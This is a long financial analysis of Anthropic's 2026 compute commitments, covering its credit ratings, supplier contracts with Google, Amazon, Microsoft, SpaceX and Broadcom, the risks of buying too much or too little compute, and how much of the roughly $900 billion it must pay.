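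The suppliers' promises of funding are weakest in exactly that case. Before the November sale, Anthropic could call on up to $77 billion of convertible notes from Amazon, Broadcom and Google, according to *Anthropic能拿下“股市最大IPO”，却未必能有“债市投资级* (董, 2026). Google's purchase has since cut this to about $67 billion. Google can delay its remaining share if Anthropic misses revenue targets, and Amazon releases money only as new capacity arrives. Anthropic says it has always exceeded Google's targets, but it has less need of a loan when it is exceeding them. Broadcom's notes are more useful in a bad year, though at 9% or more they are expensive.

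### What credit analysts think

Rating agencies grade borrowers by how likely they are to repay. Grades of BBB− or higher are "investment grade" and lower ones are speculative, or "junk". Many insurers and pension funds cannot hold much junk debt, so the boundary affects how much a company can borrow as well as the interest it pays.

The Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA) gave Anthropic a BB+ in June, the highest junk grade. 许, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that KBRA had seen figures for revenue and adjusted operating income and a forecast for the second quarter, but none for free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment. KBRA's analysts used a risk score instead of a full financial model. The rating is therefore weak evidence for the sceptics, and second-quarter revenue later exceeded the forecast.

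The three agencies that matter most to bond investors, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, had not published ratings by 23 November. Banks had been pressing for quick investment-grade ratings for both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026). Blackstone, one of the firms behind the June chip deal, had expected Anthropic to get an investment-grade rating, but by late October it was telling its investors to expect a junk rating, as EconoTimes' *FT* (2026) relayed. Blackstone knows Anthropic's finances better than most, although lenders also earn more from borrowers with poor ratings.

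*The Wall Street Journal* found in November that managers of large bond funds also expected a BB grade. One of them, Craig Manchuck of Osterweis Capital Management, asked how to price a company that had promised to spend $900 billion "over the next two years". The commitments in fact run to 2045, as Radar Digital noted in its account of the report. But 董 quoted Tony Trzcinka of Impax Asset Management as saying that Anthropic's present debts would support an investment-grade rating, though the outcome depended on how the agencies treated its future payments, its short history and its circular relations with suppliers.

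A junk rating would not ruin Anthropic by itself. In the June deal, the junior debt yielded about 8.5%, while the senior debt paid 5.75%. On $18 billion of junior debt, that difference is about $500 million a year, which is small for a company with $16.8 billion of revenue in a quarter. It is less clear how much junk debt investors would buy. If the largest sources of money were partly closed to Anthropic, Hutcheson's finding that finance is unlikely to be the first limit on AI developers would be less certain to apply to it.

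### The Bank of England's warning

The Bank of England had a wider worry about the effects on everyone else. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that stress in one market was becoming more likely to spread to others.

The Bank of England expected the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of bonds for AI in 2026, over twice the previous year's figure and about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). It put their total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, including existing debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees. Faisal (2026) explained in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread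 Stress* that this figure measures what the companies have promised and is not a forecast of losses. Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX, which are among the six companies counted, all rent computers to Anthropic.

The warning supports the fourth premise better than the first three. The Bank was judging how the industry's debts are connected, and its conclusion would hold even if Anthropic had ordered the right amount of compute. But the warning also means that a mistake by Anthropic could affect people who have never bought its shares, through the bonds of companies that built data centres for it.

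### Who would bear the loss

If Anthropic went bankrupt, its shareholders would lose first, because creditors are paid before them. Amazon and Google would together bear more than a quarter of the shareholders' loss. Amazon also holds Anthropic notes, and it has an advantage over other lenders because, when the notes mature, it can choose to recover the principal by withholding money it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements.

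The banks that provide Anthropic's $15 billion credit line are better protected than most creditors because they hold guarantees and collateral. They will release these only if at least two of the main rating agencies rate Anthropic investment grade.

Cloud providers would be left with idle machines and a claim for unpaid minimum payments. How much they lost would depend on why Anthropic had failed. If its customers had moved to OpenAI or Google, those companies would need the machines. If businesses had lost interest in AI generally, the providers would struggle to rent the machines out at the old price.

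Broadcom could lose money in the most ways. Anthropic is due to pay it about $125 billion in rent over five years, and Broadcom may by then have accepted notes for up to a third of that. It would also have to honour its guarantees to the lenders in the June deal. The junior lenders have no such guarantee and would depend on what the chips could still earn, and chips lose value quickly as better ones appear.

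Suppliers would have good reason to renegotiate before any of this happened. Neither Google nor Amazon would gain by destroying its stake in Anthropic to collect one year's bill. At the offer price, Google's shares are worth about $147 billion and Amazon's about $161 billion, excluding Amazon's remaining notes. The minimum payments Anthropic owes over the full contracts are about $115 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon.

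But that comparison uses a share price from a good month. If Anthropic were close to default, its shares would be worth far less, so its suppliers would have less reason to be patient. Amazon and Google also sell competing AI and might gain some of Anthropic's customers if it failed. Broadcom's stake is tiny compared with the rent it is owed, though its guarantees give it another reason to keep Anthropic in business. SpaceX took no part in the placement and could give notice and rent its computers to someone else.

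A renegotiation would probably hurt shareholders too. Suppliers that agreed to later or smaller payments would want something in return, and the obvious thing for Anthropic to offer is new shares, which would dilute existing shareholders' stakes.

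## The case that Anthropic has bought too little

The opposite criticism is based on Anthropic's shortage of compute in 2026. A developer without enough compute has to ration customers' usage, pay more for machines at short notice, or take chips from its own researchers.

Customers were the first to notice signs of a shortage. The weekday limits in force in April began in late March, when an Anthropic engineer announced that subscribers would use up their allowances faster at busy times, to manage growing demand. Anthropic lifted these limits for paying users of Claude Code in May, on the day it announced its first agreement with SpaceX, and doubled their five-hour allowance. Because the limits were loosened when the new machines came, Anthropic had probably been short of hardware. Its accounts don't show what the rationing cost, because subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee and Anthropic would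 lose revenue only if they cancelled.

### The third quarter of 2026

The cost of renting machines in a hurry is easier to see in the third-quarter results that Anthropic added to its S-1.

| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| All operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
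| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic blamed the loss "primarily" on two items. One was $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under multi-year contracts. The other was $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the swing from profit to loss is weak evidence of a compute shortage.

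The adjusted margin is better evidence because it leaves out the donations and stock-based pay. It fell by four percentage points, and Anthropic again named short-term compute as the main reason. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that price cuts and contractual discounts had also taken about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters. If customers had paid the old prices for the same use, the margin would have been nearly 18%. Competition may therefore have hurt the margin as much as the compute shortage did.

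The $5.0 billion was also more than the $4.3 billion rise in the compute bill, so some of it must have gone to replacing other capacity or continuing rentals that had begun in the spring.

Customers also may not have wanted all of the extra machines. Revenue grew by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, less than the $6.8 billion it grew in the second. Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown to unpopular models and a strong rival, which would reduce demand. Anthropic told investors that it buys short-term compute "during periods of high demand", but the bill covers research as well as customers. The company could have been short of machines in July and had some to spare by September.

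### Who filled the gap

Anthropic has not named the supplier of its short-term compute, but it was probably SpaceX. In the third quarter SpaceX earned $5.03 billion, more than a third of its revenue, from a client it called Customer B. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares that figure with Anthropic's $5.0 billion and notes that Bloomberg identified the client as Anthropic. Neither company's filing connects the two numbers. The May agreement, at $1.25 billion a month, would account for only $3.75 billion a quarter, so Anthropic must have taken more capacity during the summer. Forlini reported that Anthropic signed deals with SpaceX from May to October worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029.

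The contracts can run until 2029, but either side can end them on 90 days' notice once their initial periods expire in January and March 2027. At full delivery they will cost about $3.1 billion a month, and Cape Fear Advisors expected Anthropic to drop them before its other contracts as cheaper capacity arrived. SpaceX develops Grok, a competitor to Claude, and could also end the contracts to take its chips back before Anthropic has replaced them.

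The large cloud providers pose a similar risk. Anthropic warned in the S-1 that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs", according to Forlini. Anthropic has some protection because its software can move work between different makes of chip and different clouds, which gives it more sources of capacity than a company tied to one kind of chip would have.

### What the premium was worth

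Anthropic has said that short-term compute costs "significantly more" than long-term compute, but not how much more. If the difference were just 13%, the premium included in the $5.0 billion would have been about $575 million, enough to explain the whole operating loss.

The premium also affects how much a company should order in advance. The newsvendor model assumed that a company without enough compute loses the sale. Suppose that it can instead rent the missing machines at a premium p, and that customers pay enough to cover the higher price. Each dollar of long-term compute it failed to order then costs it only p, while each idle dollar still costs a full dollar. The best long-term order covers demand with probability

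p/(1 + p).

| Assumed premium | Extra cost on $5.0 billion | Best chance that long-term contracts cover demand |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $1.0 billion | 20% |
| 50% | $1.7 billion | 33% |
| 100% | $2.5 billion | 50% |

Without a short-term market, the model gave a best chance of 52% when a dollar of compute earned $2.08. With such a market, at any premium in the table, Anthropic should order less in advance than it would without one, and should expect to pay the premium often. Renting $5.0 billion of expensive machines in one quarter is therefore compatible with good planning. The calculation fails if nobody has spare machines to rent, and SpaceX had an unusual amount of capacity it was willing to sell to a competitor.

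### Did caution cause the shortage?

Amodei's best-known warnings came too late to explain most of the shortfall. If capacity takes one to two years to arrive, Anthropic had to order its machines for the third quarter of 2026 between summer 2024 and summer 2025. Amodei spoke about the "real dilemma" in December 2025.

Anthropic would have had to forecast extraordinary growth to order enough computing power in advance. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12.3 times its level a year earlier. If compute needs rise in line with revenue, ordering for tenfold growth, the assumption Amodei later called ruinous, would still have given Anthropic only about four-fifths of the capacity it needed.

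The bet would also have been dangerous. If the premium was 50%, the computers for the third quarter of 2026 would have cost about $8 billion under long-term contracts. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If it had promised then to pay $8 billion a quarter a year later, and revenue had only tripled, its sales would have covered about half the bill.

The charge that Anthropic bought too little computing power is more convincing for early 2026. Its revenue roughly doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, yet it did not sign with SpaceX until May. The Amodeis had chosen not to plan for another year of tenfold growth and had accepted the risk of running short, and what happened in the third quarter was partly the result. Whether that was a mistake depends on how many customers Anthropic lost, and its accounts don't include that number.

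Anthropic has since found a way to delay part of the decision. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips in data centres that other companies run for it. It secures the buildings and power early but puts off ordering chips until, according to the filing, its "specific compute needs are more certain". If it overestimates demand, it would then have too many buildings but fewer idle chips. However, its leases with Broadcom already cover chips, so it has already committed to some.

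### OpenAI's opposite bet

OpenAI ordered computing power early and heavily. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, when its annualized revenue was about $20 billion. He wrote on X that having too little computing power was a bigger and more likely danger to OpenAI than having too much. He added that the company already had to limit the use of its products and hold back new features.

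OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, argued in January 2026 that more compute would have brought in customers faster. She cited the growth in OpenAI's capacity from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualized revenue rose from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. But the figures fit equally well with revenue growth driving the growth in compute, since a company whose sales grow tenfold can afford ten times as many computers.

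The two companies were closer than the totals suggest. In 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts and Anthropic had 1.4. By February 2026, OpenAI was telling investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, according to CNBC. That is much less than Altman's figure, though it covers a shorter period. Anthropic now has contracts for about $450 billion over nearly the same years.

OpenAI's bet looked shaky in early December. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) carried a headline about OpenAI missing an internal revenue target and American technology shares falling sharply before the market opened. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* linked to a report of stagnant revenue at OpenAI and a forecast that it would burn $45 billion. Amodei predicted these problems for a company that orders too much computing power, although weak sales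 could have other causes.

OpenAI has not gained a clear technical lead either. On an Anthropic index that combines many tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 in November and Anthropic's best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. The comparison favours Anthropic because it tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one.

### Will Anthropic need more?

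After reading the first version of the S-1 in October, Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion and added, "They will need more." Within a week, the company raised its commitment to Google's cloud from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion.

Cape Fear Advisors' two revenue projections for the four quarters to September 2027 offer a rough test of whether Anthropic has bought enough compute. If revenue keeps growing at the third quarter's rate, it will total $193.6 billion. If the growth rate keeps falling as steeply as it did between the second and third quarters, growth will almost stop and revenue will total $81.7 billion. If compute still costs 58 cents per dollar of revenue, as it did in the third quarter, Anthropic would need about $112 billion of compute in the first case and $47 billion in the second, compared with the roughly $70 billion of payments due that year.

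Mowshowitz is therefore right about the near future if growth continues at anything like its recent pace, and wrong if it stalls. Better efficiency would narrow the gap but not close it, since the fast case would still require about $93 billion at the second quarter's 48 cents. Payments only approximate capacity, because some of the money may go to sites that open later and SpaceX's contracts could run beyond their notice dates.

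Contracted machines may also arrive late or not at all. Anthropic warned investors that some suppliers depend on outside lenders, and that capacity might be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" if those suppliers could not borrow. In October Musk wrote on X that lenders had almost stopped financing companies that depended on AI data centres for their revenue. He has an interest in saying so, because SpaceX competes with those companies to rent out machines. If he is right, Anthropic could run short of computing power even with $900 billion of contracts.

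Mowshowitz also read the S-1 as saying that Anthropic's main business strategy is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to competitors if this fails. A company with that strategy could want far more compute than its customers use.

### Does a shortage starve research?

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published evidence on this question in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He was replying to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers limit their models according to pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and a program rewards good results.

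Kaplan wrote that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent growth in ability, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. He thought a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that number in any one training run.

Such a run costs little compared with Anthropic's total spending on compute. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and rents for $3 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ calculations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost roughly $210 million, or about 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter. The largest models may cost more. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic had said "most" models, so Fable and perhaps Opus 5.5 could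 have exceeded the figure.

Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers need it to generate training data, run reinforcement learning and test ideas, including those that lead to better algorithms. The total for a finished model leaves out most of this work. A shortage of chips could therefore slow progress even if every final training run were cheap.

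Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, tried to estimate how much. He used a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

In this model, halving research compute while keeping the same labour would slow progress by about 27%. Labour includes work done by AI, so if Claude makes researchers twice as productive, a company has good reason to double their compute too. The evaluation group METR had estimated that AI was responsible for 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli used the model to revise that estimate, cutting AI's share to less than half and attributing much of the rest to compute.

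Tadepalli's result assumes that research compute has a constant price. According to a summary in Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article written by a Claude model, METR's figure of 80% would hold only if the cost of extra compute rose about two and a half times with each doubling. In the third quarter, Anthropic's additional machines were more expensive than the ones it had reserved, which is evidence that the cost does rise. To get more research compute, Anthropic would have had to pay that higher price or take machines from customers. AI may therefore deserve more of the credit than Tadepalli gave it, though nothing in Anthropic's accounts suggests that the cost rises as steeply as METR's figure would require.

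The shortage did not stop research. The strongest internal models Anthropic listed for August, September and November scored 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3 on its index. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported METR's November finding that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Barlark, METR also expected no serious shortage of compute for experiments over the next twelve months.

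But one of the Anthropic researchers METR interviewed said that writing code was no longer a bottleneck, which left only ideas and compute. Fast progress doesn't rule out a shortage, since the researchers might have gone faster with more chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers disclose how they divide their compute. Regular disclosures would show whether researchers lose compute when customers need more.

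## How binding the $900 billion of commitments is

The disagreement over whether Anthropic has bought too much compute or too little is partly about what the company owes. In the S-1 amendment of 10 November, Anthropic put its purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, most of it for computing. It must pay some of that even if every customer leaves. Other payments fall due only if a supplier finances and builds a data centre. Anthropic can also leave its SpaceX contracts with three months' notice once their opening periods end.

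The payments run until 2045. EconoTimes, citing the amendment, reported that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The larger figure almost certainly includes the smaller one, because Anthropic expects nearly all the remaining commitments to fall due after 2030.

| Period | Payments due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
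| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

The heaviest bills come between late 2027 and 2030, when they average about three times Anthropic's rate of compute spending in the third quarter of 2026. Its largest cloud contracts run out between 2033 and 2036, and if it is still growing it will have signed others, so the low average after 2030 doesn't mean that it expects to need fewer computers. Distant payments are also easier to bear, since at 6% interest about 50 cents set aside today would cover a dollar due at the end of 2038.

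### Why the published totals differ

Anthropic left the total for its commitments blank in its public filing of 26 October, so journalists and analysts calculated their own. The Information had already published one in September, in *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Global Data Center Hub (2026) warned in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* that the filing's measures overlapped and could not simply be added together.

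| Total | Date in 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $517 billion | September | Deals signed over 11 months |
| Up to $750 billion | 21 October | Contracts in the draft S-1, plus up to $150 billion still in negotiation |
| $475 billion | 26 October | Cloud contracts, with SpaceX at its maximum |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | 26 October | $417 billion of agreements, plus extra Google capacity for 2028 to 2031 |
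| Up to $750 billion | 26 October | The $475 billion, plus chip leases |
| About $800 billion | October | Mowshowitz's reading of the first public S-1 |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Anthropic's own total of purchases and leases |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November | The same total, updated |

The $475 billion comes from Kahn, who called it a minimum and wrote that $389.9 billion of it was with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX. Those four contracts, as they stood on 26 October, add up to exactly $389.9 billion if SpaceX's is counted at its maximum of $120.5 billion, so the "minimum" includes a great deal of money that Anthropic can avoid spending. The other $85 billion is close to the $86 billion maximum that Parekh listed for Nscale and Lambda, two smaller companies that rent out AI chips.

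Kahn's larger figure is also easy to reconstruct. Adding $125.2 billion of rent for leased chips and $150 billion of extra Google capacity to the $475 billion gives $750.2 billion. But the $150 billion is the top of Anthropic's estimate of $125 billion to $150 billion for the Google capacity, which it left out of its table of obligations. That capacity is probably what Parekh described in the draft as still in negotiation.

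The same estimate explains the range in Forlini's total. Forlini dated the other $417 billion to a deal signed on 31 December 2025, which does not match the accounts. On that day, according to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic had $54.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchase commitments and about $50.2 billion of leases that had not yet started. It signed its large contracts with Google, Amazon and SpaceX the following spring. Since Anthropic's financial year ends on 31 December, the $417 billion probably consists of agreements it made after that date.

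By 30 June 2026, the purchase commitments had reached about $265.6 billion, and the leases that had not started had reached $321.4 billion. New and amended agreements then added about $245 billion. The total of about $832 billion is near Mowshowitz's figure, but it is unreliable because some of the amounts overlap.

Anthropic's two November totals are the best guide, because the company was counting its own contracts. The first, $895.4 billion, covered purchases and leases signed before and after 30 September, "substantially all" of them for compute and infrastructure, as Rijo quoted. The total rose by $5.5 billion in the eight days before the next amendment.

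### What Anthropic owes each supplier

The amendments give the terms of the large cloud contracts, and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists them contract by contract. In the table, TPUs are AI chips that Google designs, and Trainium is Amazon's equivalent.

| Supplier | Amount | Term | Chips | Minimum payment | Right to cancel | Does payment depend on delivery? |
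|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | TPUs | Yes, Anthropic pays any shortfall | Only if Google commits a material breach and does not fix it | In practice |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Trainium | Yes, Anthropic pays any shortfall | Only if Amazon commits a material breach and does not fix it | In practice |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Nvidia | Yes | For Microsoft's breach, or for capacity it has not delivered | Yes, by contract |
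| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Nvidia | Monthly fee until exit | Either side, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 | Fee rises as capacity arrives |
| Broadcom | $125.2 billion, before interest | Five years | TPUs | Fixed quarterly rent | None reported | Rent starts with the lease |
| Nscale and Lambda | About $85 billion | Not reported | Nvidia | Not reported | Parts lapse if the supplier lacks money or premises | Yes |

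Google, Amazon and Microsoft have the firmest claims, together worth $276.2 billion. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) noted that a "non-cancelable" contract still leaves some protection against a supplier that fails to perform. Sean pointed out that the cloud companies earn the money only as they deliver working capacity, but only Microsoft's contract explicitly lets Anthropic cancel undelivered capacity. Microsoft told its investors in late October that some of the chips it rents from others were running late.

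A minimum is also a poor guide to how much Anthropic will spend. In April, Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported a commitment of more than $100 billion over a decade for up to 5 gigawatts. The final minimum of $110.0 billion averages $11 billion a year, which would pay for roughly one gigawatt at Amodei's estimate of $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt a year. Amazon's own chips may be cheaper, and the capacity will build up slowly, but the gap between one gigawatt and five is large. Anthropic would probably pay far more than the minimum if it used all 5 gigawatts, and in a bad year it could cut its spending a lot before reaching the minimum.

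The bills also grow over time, which an average doesn't show. Sean spread the three cloud minimums evenly over their terms and got about $34 billion a year. Anthropic's table of purchase commitments starts lower and climbs, from $5.2 billion in the last quarter of 2026 to $29.2 billion in 2027 and $44.4 billion in 2028, according to Cape Fear Advisors. These figures exclude leases that have not started and contracts signed after September.

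The smaller suppliers are less certain to deliver. Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to obtain financing, and $34.9 billion of the Lambda commitment ends if Lambda cannot secure the lease on its building. A separate arrangement with the chip maker AMD, for up to 2 gigawatts from 2027 according to Vested Finance's *Anthropic is spending billions to make sure AI demand never runs out*, still depends on the companies agreeing on price, financing and capacity. Nscale is the extreme case, because one year of Anthropic's commitment is worth about 23 times Nscale's annual revenue, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding it Up* (2026). A company that small has to borrow nearly everything it needs to build the data centres, and its lenders will look mainly at whether Anthropic can pay.

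No public list covers the whole $900.9 billion. For example, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion over seven years to the internet company Akamai, which Anthropic's prospectus never mentions. The amounts in the table plus the Akamai contract total about $619 billion, even with SpaceX at its maximum. The remaining $280 billion or more is probably in the AMD deal and in long leases on buildings and power supplies.

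### Leaving SpaceX

The later SpaceX contracts also include the first one's 90-day exit, but Anthropic now has to wait longer to use it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) valued the original agreement assuming it would run until May 2029. But either side could give notice after three months, so Anthropic could have left by early November 2026, having paid at most $7.5 billion.

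Anthropic and SpaceX amended their agreement and added capacity between May and October. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the monthly fee rises from $1.25 billion to about $3.1 billion once all the machines are running, which Anthropic expects in December. Anthropic cannot give notice on one agreement until January 2027 or on the other until March, so it would have to pay for the first until at least early April and the second until at least the end of May.

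Nobody outside the companies knows how the fee divides between the two agreements, or what Anthropic pays in October and November while machines are still arriving. If Anthropic pays between the third quarter's monthly average and the full rate in those months, leaving at the first opportunity would cost it roughly $16 billion to $25 billion from October onwards, at most about a fifth of the $120.5 billion in the headlines.

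Musk wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short contract term. When SEC staff later asked why SpaceX had not filed the Anthropic agreements publicly, it replied that its business did not depend on them, because either side could leave without penalty and other customers would readily take the machines. That was a fair argument while chips were scarce. If demand for AI fell, SpaceX might struggle to find another customer, and the right to leave would be worth far more to Anthropic.

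### What each kind of contract costs when demand falls

Suppose Anthropic has promised a supplier $10 billion a year for five years, but after the first year its customers never need more than half the capacity.

Under a take-or-pay contract, Anthropic still owes $40 billion over the remaining four years and wastes $20 billion of that. The waste could be smaller if the supplier lets Anthropic spend the minimum on newer chips, or if the minimum applies to the whole term, because Anthropic could then use less in one year and more in another.

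With a 90-day exit, Anthropic would give notice and pay $2.5 billion for the last three months. It would then have to rent the half of the machines it still needed from another supplier, although they should be easy to find in a slump.

If a contract depends on delivery, Anthropic owes nothing if the supplier never delivers. Once the data centre is running, Anthropic owes the same as under any other minimum commitment. The delivery conditions do not let it cancel if it loses its own customers, but they may still help in a slump. Lenders who see demand for AI falling will be slow to finance new data centres, so more of Anthropic's suppliers would fail to meet their conditions than in a boom. This protection is unreliable, because lenders could also lose confidence in a small supplier when Anthropic badly needed its machines.

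A chip lease commits Anthropic to particular machines. In this example, Anthropic would owe the full $40 billion of rent even though newer chips might make those machines uncompetitive by the fourth year. The Broadcom notes that Rijo described would only postpone part of the rent and increase the amount owed.

One advantage of the lease is that it ends after five years, while a ten-year contract with Amazon would run five years longer. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, Broadcom supports the chips' remaining value for the senior lenders in the June chip deal. If old chips become nearly worthless, much of that loss falls on Broadcom instead of Anthropic.

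### Anthropic's own data centres

Anthropic owns very little of what people call its own data centres. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, compared with $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure. Under Anthropic Direct, it has sites to itself but still rents the chips, buildings and power. The first of these sites opened in 2026. Fluidstack, the developer of the Texas and New York sites, is one of the companies that build and operate them.

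A dedicated building gives Anthropic more control than an ordinary cloud contract. Anthropic can decide later which make of chip to install, and it does not have to order the chips, which are the larger expense, until 12 to 18 months before it needs them. It also told investors that its cloud providers, which compete with it, could learn about its strategy from its orders.

But some of the power and building contracts last 20 years, four times as long as a five-year chip lease. They include take-or-pay payments and a price that rises every year. If the price rose 3% a year, the last year's payment would be about 75% higher than the first. At sites that generate their own electricity from gas, Anthropic must also pay for the fuel, with no cap on the cost.

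If demand fell in 2030, Anthropic could let its chip leases expire over the following years and still owe money for the buildings into the 2040s. It might find another tenant, since sites with a power supply are scarce, but probably not if businesses had given up on AI. Buying the buildings would avoid the 20-year lease, but Anthropic would have to raise the money upfront and would still need to find a tenant or buyer if demand fell.

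Anthropic Direct therefore gives Anthropic more freedom than the SpaceX contract to choose its chips and delay ordering them, but less freedom to leave. That trade is sensible for a company that expects to need computers for decades but does not know how many it will need in two years. In a lasting slump, Anthropic would be better off with the SpaceX contract.

The arrangements could also cost Anthropic more than the published total. Besides the uncapped fuel costs, Anthropic has guaranteed up to $500 million of a data centre operator's power contract and has publicly promised to cover any increase in consumers' electricity prices that its data centres cause.

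### How much Anthropic cannot avoid

In the amendment of 2 November, Anthropic disclosed that about $213.8 billion of its $895.4 billion in commitments came from arrangements that a party could already terminate, or that still had conditions to meet, such as a supplier securing funding, premises or regulatory approval. If that amount has not changed since, about $687 billion of the $900.9 billion is firm.

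The firm commitments may total less than $687 billion because Anthropic could cancel some months of its SpaceX contract, and those months do not seem to be part of the $213.8 billion. June to September 2027 alone would cost about $12.4 billion at SpaceX's full rate, but only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion falls due by the end of that September. The cancellable months must therefore be included in the $687 billion, unless Anthropic left them out of its total.

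Anthropic probably counted its SpaceX payments only up to the earliest date it could leave. In the November amendment, $69.8 billion was due in the year to September 2027. Cape Fear Advisors expected about $45.8 billion of this to go to Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom and other long-term suppliers. Subtracting that and the $4.3 billion leaves $19.7 billion. This is too little for a full year of SpaceX, which would cost at least $34 billion, but it fits the $16 billion to $25 billion cost of leaving at the first opportunity. If Anthropic did count later SpaceX payments, about $100 billion more is avoidable, and the firm amount drops to roughly $587 billion.

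AIStockWire examined individual contracts and classed $441.7 billion as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable. Its list covers $671.5 billion of Anthropic's contracts, about three quarters of the company's own total, so the $441.7 billion is best read as a minimum.

A reasonable estimate is that Anthropic must pay $590 billion to $690 billion if its suppliers deliver, or about two thirds to three quarters of the $900 billion. The upper end is more likely. The sceptics are right that most of the money is committed, although Anthropic would owe nothing for a data centre that a supplier never builds.

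The firm payments due by the end of 2030 could total anywhere from $238 billion, if all the conditional payments fall due by then, to $447 billion, if hardly any do. If the conditional payments follow the same schedule as the rest, the figure is about $350 billion. The amount due in the year to September 2027 is almost certain. Anthropic would still owe about $66 billion for that year even if it gave SpaceX notice at the first opportunity and lost every contract that depends on a condition.

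## Whether revenue can keep up with the bills

Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion. In the year to September 2027, it is due to pay $70.7 billion, about fifteen times as much, for purchases and leases that are nearly all for computing. Such a bill is conceivable only because the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third quarter alone.

According to the S-1 figures that Parekh collected, Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. In February, Amodei gave higher figures of $1 billion for 2024 and $9 billion to $10 billion for 2025. The two sets are not comparable, because Amodei was probably quoting annualized revenue at the end of each year, which for a company growing this fast is more than double what it earned during the year. Revenue grew roughly tenfold a year on either measure.

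### Revenue per dollar of compute

The table compares the first three quarters of 2025 and 2026, in billions of dollars. Several compute figures are calculated from published growth rates and ratios.

| Quarter | Revenue, 2025 | Compute, 2025 | Compute as share of revenue | Revenue, 2026 | Compute, 2026 | Compute as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 0.9 | 251% | 4.7 | 3.4 | 72% |
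| Second | 0.8 | 1.4 | 176% | 11.6 | 5.6 | 48% |
| Third | 1.4 | 2.0 | 148% | 17.0 | 9.9 | 58% |

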